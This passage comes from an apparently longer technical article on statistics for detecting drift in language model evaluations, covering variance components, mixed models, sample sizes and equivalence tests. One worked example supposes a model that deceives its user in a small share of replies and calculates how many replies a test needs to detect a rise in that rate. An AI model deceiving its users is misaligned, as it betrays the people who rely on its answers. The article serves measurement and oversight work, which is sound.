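A variance estimate of zero can also come from the measurement setup. Anand sent requests through a gateway that stored earlier replies, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeated measurements were exact copies. The judges looked perfectly consistent until the reply identifiers showed that replies were being reused.

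### Restricted maximum likelihood

Mean squares work well when every question has the same number of replies. In real data the numbers are often unequal, because calls fail, filters drop replies, and teams add questions halfway through the year. No single number can then replace the multiplier of 5. In crossed designs with gaps, the sums of squares also depend on the order in which the analyst removes the factors, so reasonable formulas give different estimates of the components.

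*Maximum likelihood* avoids the choice of formula. It picks the component values that make the observed data most probable, usually assuming normal distributions. But it underestimates variances because it treats the estimated means as the true ones. For three sessions with scores of 83, 85 and 87 percent, the squared distances from the mean add up to 8. Maximum likelihood divides this by 3 and gives a variance of 2.7, whereas the unbiased estimate divides by 2 and gives 4. The bias grows with the number of means estimated. If an analyst fits a separate fixed mean to every prompt and has two replies to each, as in Kaplan's design, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance within prompts is on average half the true value, however many prompts there are.

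Patterson and Thompson solved this in 1971 for field trials with blocks of unequal size. Their method, *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML), uses only combinations of the data in which the means cancel out. The three sessions give two such combinations, (87 − 83)/√2 = 2.83 and (83 + 87 − 2 × 85)/√6 = 0. Both have an expected value of zero, whatever the true mean is, and the same variance as the sessions. The REML estimate of that variance is the average of their squares, (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

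REML also weights each question sensibly when the data are unbalanced. With the components above, a question's average has a variance of 0.024 + 0.08 = 0.104 if it has one reply, and 0.024 + 0.004 = 0.028 if it has 20. The question with 20 replies should therefore count 3.7 times as much towards the overall mean, rather than equally or 20 times as much. But these weights depend on the components being estimated, so the software has to alternate between updating the weights and re-estimating the components until the values settle.

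When the design is balanced, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares, provided no component comes out negative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used a balanced crossed design in which seven language models from different providers scored managers' answers in the same 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34 percent of the variance lay between calls and 33 percent between providers. Another 32 percent was residual, which includes differences in how each provider's model responded to particular calls.

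Anand considers REML better for a single definitive analysis, but used mean squares because the study had to repeat the calculation for many sets of judges and systems. Anand also used a *parametric bootstrap* to measure the uncertainty. This method simulates hundreds of new datasets from the fitted model, estimates the components in each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the estimates for each component. It suits small components, whose errors are lopsided because the estimates can't go far below zero.

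### Mixed models for yes-or-no scores

The models above treat a score as a number that can rise or fall without limit. If replies score 0 or 1, a question with a 98 percent success rate cannot gain five percentage points, and its replies vary much less than those to a question with a 50 percent rate. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem near the ends of their judges' scales. They kept the linear model because the alternative doesn't give the simple variance formulas they needed.

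A *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM) moves the effects to another scale. It describes a question's success rate p by its *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value:

logit(pᵢ) = μ + aᵢ

The aᵢ usually follow a normal distribution, and each reply is a draw with success rate pᵢ. The model is called "mixed" because it can contain fixed effects, such as the month, alongside random ones. A fall of 1 on the logit scale lowers the success rate on one question from 85 to 68 percent, but on another only from 98 to 95 percent.

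The results have to be converted back into percentages. If μ is 2 and the aᵢ have a standard deviation of 1.5, a question of medium difficulty has a success rate of 88 percent. The average over all questions is only 81 percent, because hard questions can fall much further below 88 than easy ones can rise above it. Converting μ alone would therefore overstate the population score by seven points.

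Two recent studies use random effects in this way. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes one for each prompt to account for repeated answers under different conditions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, treating the research papers as a random factor and the questions and language models as fixed. It finds no evidence of a difference between four of the language models and the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its formula assumes that a difficult paper is equally difficult for every language model on the logit scale. In a drift check, the same assumption would rule out a change that affects only some questions. An analyst can allow for such a change by adding a random effect for the combination of question and month, but needs several replies per combination to estimate it well.

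Keller and colleagues tested generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) on simulated data and on 22 language models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's summary, a well-specified GLMM gave nearly the same population scores as plain averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. Plain averaging with the usual standard error was still valid for estimating these scores. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulties are distributed. For example, a normal curve on the logit scale fits the difficulties poorly if a language model nearly always passes 27 of 30 questions and nearly always fails the other three.

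The GLMMs also estimated how difficult each question was. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulty. In another comparison, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: word problems about small tables, and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Scores varied more between questions on the table task, and more between replies to the same question on the logic task. These are largely the same finding, because scores of 0 and 1 that average 0.83 have a total variance of about 0.14, so a task with more variance between questions must have less within them. The split matters to a tester because repeating questions removes more of the error on the logic task than on the table task.

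### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A GLMM estimates each component as a single number. A *Bayesian* analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to each unknown quantity before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. The posterior for the average score reflects the uncertainty in the components, including the possibility that a component is small but not zero.

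Bayesian analysts usually combine this with *partial pooling*, which pulls uncertain averages towards the overall mean. Non-Bayesian mixed models do this too. In the example with 30 questions, the question component is 0.024 and an average of five replies has a luck variance of 0.016, so a question's own average gets a weight of 0.024/(0.024 + 0.016) = 0.6. If three of its five replies are acceptable and the overall rate is 88 percent, the estimate for that question is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 88, or about 71 percent.

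Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a framework and software package for such models, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They recommend it especially when testers have fewer than about 20 data points per evaluation. Testers may have so few because a single run of a complex task can cost hundreds of dollars.

Their opening example uses results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The 95 percent intervals are 44 to 49 percent for coding and 83 to 85 percent for reasoning. A plain average over all items is about 78 percent because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model instead puts overall performance about midway between the two domains. Which estimate is better depends on whether items or domains are the units of interest.

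Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional standard errors are overconfident because they are narrower than the model's 95 percent intervals. This comparison is unfair because a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. Ordinary 95 percent intervals calculated from the same percentages and item counts are 44 to 50 and 83 to 85, so the two methods give nearly the same precision for each domain.

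The example also shows how much a prior can affect the estimate of a spread. Its prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95 percent of the probability below about 0.2 on the logit scale, but the two domains end up 1.8 apart. The prior has little effect on the domain averages, because each is based on more than a thousand items, but it strongly influences the estimated spread between domains, which is based on only two domains. A company with three sessions would be in a similar position. It can use a Bayesian model, but should check whether a different reasonable prior changes the answer.

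The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks. Conventional tests found GPT-4o better on two of them, and the models' Bayesian intervals on those two benchmarks didn't overlap either. On its web page about the work, however, the Institute describes the Bayesian analysis as finding no meaningful differences where conventional tests had found significant ones. The intervals in the paper don't support that description.

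Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models' performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would be risky for checking drift. A company that collected very few replies in April would get a wide interval, which could easily contain the one from March, and the company would then report that the model had not changed. To support that claim, it would need an interval for the *difference* between the two months that excludes every change large enough to matter.

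Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, about ten times per setting. A model often passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A *beta-binomial* model fitted these data substantially better than a binomial one. It lets success rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution, which can have most of its weight near 0 and 1.

### How many levels a spread estimate needs

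The precision of an estimated variance component depends mainly on how many levels of that factor the data contain, whichever estimation method is used. The simplest case is k independent readings from a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ and estimated standard deviation s. Then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a *chi-squared distribution* with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With five readings, it falls between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95 percent of cases, so the 95 percent confidence interval for σ runs from √(4/11.14) = 0.60 to √(4/0.484) = 2.87 times s.

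| Levels | True standard deviation at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × estimate | 31.9 × estimate |
| 3 | 0.52 × | 6.3 × |
| 5 | 0.60 × | 2.87 × |
| 10 | 0.69 × | 1.83 × |
| 30 | 0.80 × | 1.34 × |
| 200 | 0.91 × | 1.11 × |

For larger samples, the margin is roughly 1.96/√(2(k − 1)), where k is the number of levels, so estimating the spread to within 10 percent takes about 200 levels. Ten levels are enough to distinguish a spread of 2 points from one of 5, but not from one of 3.

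These limits apply to levels that the tester observes directly. The question component is less certain because the analyst first has to subtract the random variation between replies to the same question. In the example with 30 questions and five replies each, the estimated standard deviation between questions was 15 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 24. That is 0.56 to 1.58 times the estimate, a wider range than the table gives for 30 levels.

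More replies per question reduce only the part of the error that comes from the subtraction. The standard error of the component of 0.024 is 0.011 in the original design. The company could increase the number of replies tenfold in two ways:

- 30 questions with 50 replies each: the standard error falls to 0.0067, and even infinitely many replies would only bring it down to 0.0063.
- 300 questions with five replies each: it falls to 0.0033.

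The same data can give a good estimate of one variance component and a poor estimate of another. Kaplan's design has only two replies per prompt, but the 180 pairs provide 180 degrees of freedom for estimating the average variance within prompts. Six paraphrases of each of 30 questions provide 150 degrees of freedom for the average variance between paraphrases. If the company used the same six templates before every question, it would have only five degrees of freedom for differences between templates.

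In Anand's large study, the bootstrap interval for the minimum detectable difference, which depends on components with tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, was about plus or minus 7 percent. The interval for the variance between systems, which had only 41 degrees of freedom, exceeded 100 percent of the estimate. The effective number may be even lower than 41, because the 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. For a claim about models in general, a sample of 14 models implies a true standard deviation between 0.72 and 1.61 times the estimate. For the seven providers in Boustanifar and Mansouri's data, the range is 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, if those providers can be treated as a random sample.

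Confidence intervals for a standard deviation that assume normal data can be badly wrong when the data are not normal, even in large samples. Intervals for a mean are less sensitive because means become approximately normal as samples grow. For example, if a model passes 90 percent of questions every time and fails the other 10 percent every time, a sample of 30 questions might contain one failing question or six, and the estimated variance would be about five times larger with six. The normal formula gives this variance a relative standard error of 26 percent, but the correct figure is 49 percent. Larger samples reduce both errors, but the correct one remains nearly twice as large. For questions with success rates near 0 or 1, a bootstrap that resamples whole questions is safer than the chi-squared interval, although it is also unreliable when the suite contains only a few failing questions.

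### What an uncertain spread costs as an alarm limit

A company that monitors a model wants to know whether the next reading is unusual. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same problem in defence testing, where a random effect for each day lets testers generalise beyond the few days they tested on. But a few days or sessions give a poor estimate of how much days or sessions differ.

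A *prediction interval* takes this into account. Suppose the company has k baseline readings of an unchanged model, each from a separate session. The next reading differs from the baseline average because it varies itself, with variance σ², and because the average has an error, with variance σ²/k. The company also has to replace σ with the estimate s. For normally distributed readings, the 95 percent interval for the next one is therefore

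baseline average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. (This is the same Student who helped Mercer and Hall.) With five readings, t is 2.78 and the limits lie 3.04 estimated standard deviations from the average.

The table also shows what happens if the company ignores the uncertainty and sets its limits at 1.96 estimated standard deviations. The last column assumes the company uses the correct limits, the true standard deviation of readings is 2 points, and the model's score falls by 5 points.

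| Baseline readings | Correct limits, in estimated standard deviations | False alarms with limits at 1.96 | Chance that one reading reveals the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97 | 23% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.04 | 15% | 41% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% | 56% |
| 30 | 2.08 | 6% | 66% |
| Spread and mean known exactly | 1.96 | 5% | 71% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten readings. After 30, the company gains little from a better baseline, and the main obstacle is noise in the new reading.

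The false alarm rates are averages over many possible baselines, but a company has only one. About one in eleven five-reading baselines gives an estimate less than half the true standard deviation. A company that set limits at 1.96 times such an estimate would get frequent false alarms, and might take them as confirmation of a real change. Control charts have the same problem, because they compare every new reading with limits from one baseline period. Adding each reading that falls within the limits to the baseline improves the estimate over time, but a slow drift would then shift and widen the limits, making the drift harder to detect.

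## How many questions and repeats are needed to detect a change

Variance components describe the noise in data a company already has. The company can also use them to estimate how noisy a different design would be before paying for more replies. Educational psychologists developed this method for examinations, where the choice was often between adding another essay question and adding another examiner.

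### Generalisability theory

The method belongs to *generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book and Robert Brennan covered in a 2001 textbook. The analyst first runs a *generalisability study*, which uses a pilot sample with at least two values of each source of variation to estimate the variance components. The analyst then runs a *decision study* to estimate the error variance of a proposed design before collecting its data. This involves dividing each component by the number of values the design would sample for it and adding up the results.

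The analyst also has to choose the *object of measurement*, the things the test should tell apart. These are the pupils in an examination and the versions of the model in a drift check. The theory's *relative error* leaves out whatever all the versions share, such as the difficulty of a question, while its *absolute error* includes it. A drift check needs the relative error, which depends partly on how differently the versions respond to the same question, so the pilot has to include at least two versions.

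Many decision studies report a *generalisability coefficient*, which is the variance between the objects being measured divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error variance. It is awkward for measuring drift because it depends on how much the versions differ as well as on how precise the measurement is. For example, if the relative error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the coefficient is 0.86 when the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and 0.20 when theirs is 1 point.

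*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses the coefficient to determine whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. But the variance components it reports come from a simplified analysis with a single random effect for each combination of model and prompt. That analysis can show whether more repeats would help, but it can't separate the effect of models from that of prompts.

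Messing used a decision study to project the error of 360 possible test designs, based on 141 items from a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether replies are safe. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49 percent compared with one of each, but would take nine times as many calls. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats would cut the error by only another 5 percent, and would take 120 times as many calls as the design with one judge and one wording. In a second application, to multiple-choice questions, the best use of extra calls according to the decision study was to add new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and then to add other wordings. Sending every prompt three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls.

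### The variance of a paired difference

Miller's 2024 recommendations are the usual starting point for language models. He advises testers to calculate standard errors from the scores of individual questions, and to adjust them when questions come in related groups. He also advises taking several replies per question or, where the answer is a single word, reading the model's probability for it directly. Finally, he recommends comparing two models question by question, and calculating beforehand whether the test is large enough to detect the difference testers care about.

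For the last of these he gives a formula:

questions needed = 7.85 × (ω² + reply variance of A/K + reply variance of B/K) / change²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the two models, and K is the number of replies per question from each model. The company declares drift when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, 80 percent of measured differences will exceed the threshold. The minimum detectable change is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and 7.85 is the square of that sum.

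Miller's formula is sound, but his example uses the wrong value for ω². He takes two models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, ignores reply noise, and sets ω² to 1/9. Detecting a three-point difference then takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But each model's variance is 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and 727 questions are enough.

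It has no terms for paraphrases or sessions, which the company's suite also needs. A fuller model of one scored reply is

score = version mean + question + question × version + paraphrase + paraphrase × version + session + reply noise

The company asks the same N questions, in the same P paraphrases, of both versions. When it subtracts one average from the other, the question and paraphrase terms cancel. The other terms take new values for each version, so their variances count twice:

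variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(question × version)/N + σ²(paraphrase × version)/(NP) + σ²(reply)/(NPR) + σ²(session)/S]

R is the number of replies per prompt for each version, and S is the number of sessions the company spreads them evenly across. The formula applies when each version has its own sessions, as in a monthly check.

### What the opening suite can detect

Suppose a pilot on the company's suite gave these components, which are invented but add up to the 0.1275 of a single reply in March:

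| Component | Variance | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.026 | 16.1 |
| Question × version | 0.004 | 6.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.008 | 8.9 |
| Paraphrase × version | 0.002 | 4.5 |
| Reply | 0.0874 | 29.6 |
| Session | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

With 30 questions, six paraphrases, two replies and one session a month, the variance of the difference is

2 × (0.004/30 + 0.002/180 + 0.0874/360 + 0.0001/1) = 0.00097

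The standard error is the square root of this, 3.1 points, and the minimum detectable change is 2.8 times as large, 8.7 points. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Design | Replies per month | Minimum detectable change, points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 6 paraphrases, 2 replies, one session | 360 | 8.7 |
| The same, with new questions each month | 360 | 14.8 |
| 30 questions, 10 replies per prompt | 1,800 | 6.8 |
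| 120 questions, 2 replies per prompt | 1,440 | 5.6 |
| 120 questions, 2 replies, spread over four sessions | 1,440 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited questions, one session | Unlimited | 4.0 |

The fall from 85 to 80 percent between March and April is 1.6 standard errors, so the company can't call it drift. If the model's true score fell by five points, this suite had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Any significant drop it measured would also overstate the true fall, because a measured drop has to exceed 6.1 points to count as significant.

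Writing new questions every month is the most expensive mistake in the table. To match the precision of the original 30, a company that did so would need more than 30 new questions every month, and it would lose the chance to see which questions changed. (There can be other reasons to replace questions, for example if they have leaked into training data.)

The detectable change also depends on which questions and wordings the result is meant to cover. If it only has to cover these 30 questions in these six wordings, the two interaction terms are part of what is being measured rather than error, and the detectable change falls from 8.7 points to 7.3.

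To detect a five-point change in the population score with 80 percent power, the company would need 196 questions in one session a month, or 87 questions spread over four sessions. The second plan takes fewer than half as many replies.

### A floor that more questions cannot lower

The last row of the table shows the smallest change the company can reliably detect, however many questions it asks. Session noise still has a variance of 0.0001 in each month, so with one session a month the limit is 4.0 points. Running four sessions a month halves it to 2.0 points.

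Herbert Clark raised this problem in psychology in 1973, when he criticised language studies that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. In 2014, Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd showed that if an experiment uses a fixed number of words or pictures, its statistical power can level off well below 100 percent, however many people take part. Anand finds the same kind of limit in evaluations of AI models, where it comes from the interaction between systems and judges. If a judge favours one system's style, only adding more judges can average that out, but Anand describes running more items as the field's reflexive response to noise.

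A larger suite can make false alarms more likely if the analyst ignores variation between sessions. An ordinary paired test on the question averages calculates its standard error from differences between questions, so the standard error doesn't change when a slow server lowers every question's score by a point. In this example, the false alarm rate would be 8 percent instead of 5 percent with 30 questions, 17 percent with 120, and 56 percent with 1,200. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies. The coverage of ordinary 95 percent intervals dropped as the number of items grew.

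The company therefore needs null tests to estimate the session component, unless it can run both versions in the same session. If it can, and the session affects both versions equally, 120 questions could detect a change of 3.9 points in this example.

### How many replies per question

If new questions cost nothing, one reply to each of many questions always beats several replies to fewer. But someone has to write and check a question. Let b be the variance per question that further replies can't reduce, w the reply variance, and m the number of replies per question. The error variance is then (b + w/m)/N. If a question costs c(question) and a reply costs c(reply), the budget is N × (c(question) + m × c(reply)). Multiplying the two removes N, and the product is smallest when

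m = √( (w/b) × c(question)/c(reply) )

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives this rule for a single score. In a drift check, pairing removes most of the variance between questions, which makes b much smaller and makes it more useful to collect further replies to each question. But the company pays for a question once and for the replies every month, so the cost of a reply has to be multiplied by the number of months.

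Suppose a question costs as much as 50 replies and the company keeps its six paraphrases:

| Purpose | b | Best number of replies per question and month |
|---|---|---|
| One score for one month | 0.0317 | 12 |
| A comparison of two months | 0.0043 | 22 |
| Monthly readings for a year, any two compared | 0.0043 | 9 |

The opening suite's twelve replies per question are a reasonable choice for all three. The exact number matters little. Ignoring session noise, using half or twice the best number in the two-month comparison raises the standard error by only 6 percent on the same budget.

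The same quantities limit how much repetition can help. Compared with one reply per question, any number of repeats can divide the variance by at most 1 + w/b. With one wording per question, b is 0.040 for the March score, so the limit is 3.2 and the standard error can fall by up to 44 percent. For the change between months, b is 0.006, so the limit is 15.6 and the standard error can fall by up to 75 percent, ignoring session noise. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured limits for single scores on coding problems, and all were below 2. A tester who applied those limits to a paired comparison could stop repeating too early.

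By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. Its count includes responses from human raters as well as from models, and disagreement among raters adds variance that a fixed answer key doesn't have. This is a reason to run the pilot with the scoring method that the real test will use.

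### When questions share a source

A suite of 120 questions may contain fewer than 120 independent ones, because suites often include several variants of one scenario, and a model that handles one variant badly tends to handle the others badly too. The *intraclass correlation* measures how similar results are within such a group of variants. It is the share of variance that lies between groups, the same ρ used for repeated replies to one question, and it equals the correlation between two members of a group.

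The average of m scores from one group has a variance made up of m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances, all divided by m². If each score has variance σ², this gives

σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Miller's real data include MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he ignored this grouping and 1.62 when he allowed for it. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these two errors, 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

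Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a pilot can predict the design effect for new data. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, generates many variants of a maths problem from a template. Qiu scored a small model on 100 problems at a time. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates.

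The pilot used templates from 15 original questions and gave a ρ of 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7 and the standard deviation should grow by a factor of √7.7, or 2.8. On templates from the other 85 questions, it grew by a factor of 3.5. The prediction was too low because the comparison sample of 100 templates included much of a limited pool. This kept the sample's average close to the pool's, so its standard deviation was smaller than the textbook formula gives. With a correction for this, the median predicted ratio over 20 ways of dividing the data was 3.49 and the median measured ratio was 3.52, though single predictions missed by up to 16 percent.

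If a company wants to generalise to all questions of a kind, the pool is unlimited and the textbook formula applies. The formula also worked well for confidence intervals. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Widening them by the pilot's design effect raised this to between 93 and 98 percent on the designs with shared templates. Resampling whole templates, using only the test data, reached 85 percent, because ten templates are too few to show how templates vary.

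ρ differs a lot between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified takes its programming tasks from 12 software projects, and Qiu's pilots gave a ρ of only 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Published results for other systems were enough to predict this for a typical new system.

Qiu's numbers are for single scores. The precision of a paired comparison depends on whether the *changes* in score are correlated within a source. Scores can be correlated even if the changes aren't, because a template may be equally hard in both measurements. Suppose the company's 120 questions are four variants of each of 30 scenarios, and that question-specific changes have a ρ of 0.74 within a scenario. The minimum detectable change in one session then rises from 5.6 to 6.5 points. If the changes are unrelated, it stays at 5.6.

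### Yes-or-no scores and rare behaviours

When each version gives one reply per question, the company can plan the number of questions from how often the two replies disagree, meaning that one is acceptable and the other is not. *McNemar's test* uses only the questions with disagreement, because the rest give no evidence about the direction of a change. If d is the share of questions with disagreement, the total number needed is about 7.85 × (d − change²)/change². Detecting a five-point fall takes about 460 questions if the replies disagree on 15 percent of them, and about 930 if they disagree on 30 percent.

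With a reply variance of 0.0874, two replies from an unchanged model to the same prompt conflict 17.5 percent of the time, which is twice the variance. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, planned for such conflicts when testing whether rewording a safety policy changes a judge's verdicts. They sent identical prompts three times to measure the baseline rate of changed verdicts, then subtracted it. They planned on 300 items for more than 85 percent power to detect an increase of five percentage points over the baseline, and on 200 items for 80 percent power to detect an increase of seven. Counting changed verdicts can reveal changes that cancel out in the average, such as ten questions that improve while ten others get worse.

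Rare behaviours need far more replies. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests whether emotional stories sway a model's decisions, gives the usual formula for two independent samples. Solved for the sample size, it reads

replies per version = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / change²

where p is the average of the two rates. Suppose a model deceives its user in 0.4 percent of replies, and the company wants to know if a new version does so in 0.9 percent. Then p is 0.0065, the change is 0.005, and each version needs about 4,050 replies. Even then the company would expect to see only 16 cases from the old version and 36 from the new one. With 360 replies it would expect between one and two, against about three.

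Detecting a change of half a percentage point around a rate of 50 percent would take about 157,000 replies, so there is less noise when a behaviour is rare. But an important change in a rare, serious behaviour can still be hard to detect, because its rate can more than double while rising by only half a point.

The 4,050 replies have to be independent. If a company asks each version a separate set of questions, takes twelve replies per question, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 3.2 and each version needs about 13,000 replies. The n in such formulas is also easy to misread. *The Paradox of Robustness* gives both 2.2 and 1.6 points as the detectable change for its full set of 14,618 replies. The formula gives 2.2 if 14,618 is the total for both groups and 1.6 if it is the number in each group.

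A company may prefer to test whether a model *ever* misbehaves in, say, 16 attempts. Qiu examined the equivalent score for mathematics, which is the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. On the two designs with the fewest templates, the widened intervals that had worked for average scores contained the true value in only 76 to 85 percent of cases, so this kind of score needs its own check.

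Testing many behaviours also raises the number of questions needed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested between 30 and 190 possible biases per model, and divided the 5 percent false alarm rate by that number (a *Bonferroni correction*). It detected effects of 1.5 to 6 points with 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs. A company that tracks 20 behaviours with this correction needs 3.9 standard errors instead of 2.8, and so about 1.9 times as many questions. Without the correction, it would get one false alarm a month on average. In one public comparison of models analysed with *evalci* (2026), a software library that packages Miller's methods, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't significant after such a correction.

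### Small suites and the normal approximation

The factor 2.8 and the 1.96 in confidence intervals come from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies using this distribution for averages of many independent scores, but it does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate for only 30. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that testers with fewer than a few hundred questions should use other methods.

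Researchers simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of yes-or-no results for each rate, and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained it in 92.5 percent of cases, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely, because resampling a small set can't produce results that aren't in it.

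The clearest failure is a perfect score. If a model passes all 30 of its questions, the usual standard error is √(1 × 0/30) = 0, and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for independent yes-or-no results:

- The *Wilson interval* asks which true rates are compatible with the result, using the standard error that each of those rates would imply. For 30 passes out of 30 it runs from 89 to 100 percent.
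- A Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. After s passes in n questions, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. Here its middle 95 percent runs from 88.8 to 99.9 percent.

Both performed well at every size. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian interval, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. But even when Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones.

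For grouped questions, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size tested. To compare two AI models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian model or, as a simpler substitute, a separate posterior for each AI model.

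The company can't put its suite's 360 replies into a Wilson interval, because they aren't independent. Its 30 question averages can take more values than single yes-or-no results, and if the differences between months look roughly normal, a t distribution with 29 degrees of freedom is probably adequate. This raises the multiplier only from 1.96 to 2.05. If 27 differences are near zero and three are large, neither multiplier can be trusted, and the remedy is more questions. Miller limits his method to tests with many questions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many are enough. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold because it depends on the data.

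### Concluding that nothing changed

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift between models, compared 172 pairs of scores and found a difference of 0.009, which was far from statistically significant. The smallest difference it could have detected was about 0.033, so it concludes that the data can't distinguish no effect from a small one. It estimates that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times the sample. That estimate is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the effect ran from −0.014 to 0.033.

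To support a claim of no change, the company has to choose an *equivalence bound*, the largest change in either direction that it would accept as unimportant. It then uses the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which tests whether the change is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, each at the 5 percent level. In practice, the company calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the change and declares the versions equivalent if the whole interval lies within the bounds.

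With a bound of five points, the opening suite could never confirm equivalence. Its standard error of 3.1 points gives a 90 percent interval of 5.1 points on either side, which extends past the bound even if the measured change is zero. The design with 120 questions and four sessions has a standard error of 1.6 points. It would confirm equivalence 88 percent of the time if the model hadn't changed, and 81 percent of the time if the true change were one point. For April's five-point fall in the opening suite, the 90 percent interval runs from a fall of 10.1 points to a rise of 0.1, so the company can't claim that the model drifted or that it stayed stable.

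In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models further on mathematics and programming and compared behaviours such as truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests before and after. They classified each result as shifted, equivalent or indeterminate, using a bound of five points. After training on example solutions, 18 of 60 combinations of model and measure had shifted, 32 were equivalent and 10 were indeterminate. After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, 3 had shifted, 47 were equivalent and 10 were indeterminate.

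With the measures divided more finely for two of the models, 47 of 112 results from the first kind of training were indeterminate. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model roughly halved the average drift, from 4.7 to 2.3 points, and reduced the number of shifted results from 32 to 13, but the number of indeterminate results rose to 53. A smaller change is easier to confirm as harmless only if the measurement is precise enough.

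The bound has to be based on the consequences of a change, and the company should set it before seeing the data. *The Paradox of Robustness* uses a bound of three percentage points around an approval rate of about 35 percent. The same bound would be useless for the deceptive replies in the earlier example, because a rise from 0.4 to 3 percent would count as no change.

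## Experiments that repeat the same run or the same training

The most direct way to measure normal variation is to send the same prompts to the same model again with the same settings. Two large analyses of such repeats are compatible, though their advice about whether repetition is worthwhile seems opposite because one is about a single score and the other is about a difference between two scores.

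### Five attempts at the same problem

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* tested 16 models on writing Python solutions to 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at temperature 0.3 where the provider allowed it. LeetCode's test programs accepted or rejected each of the 15,840 solutions, so the scores contain almost no judge noise.

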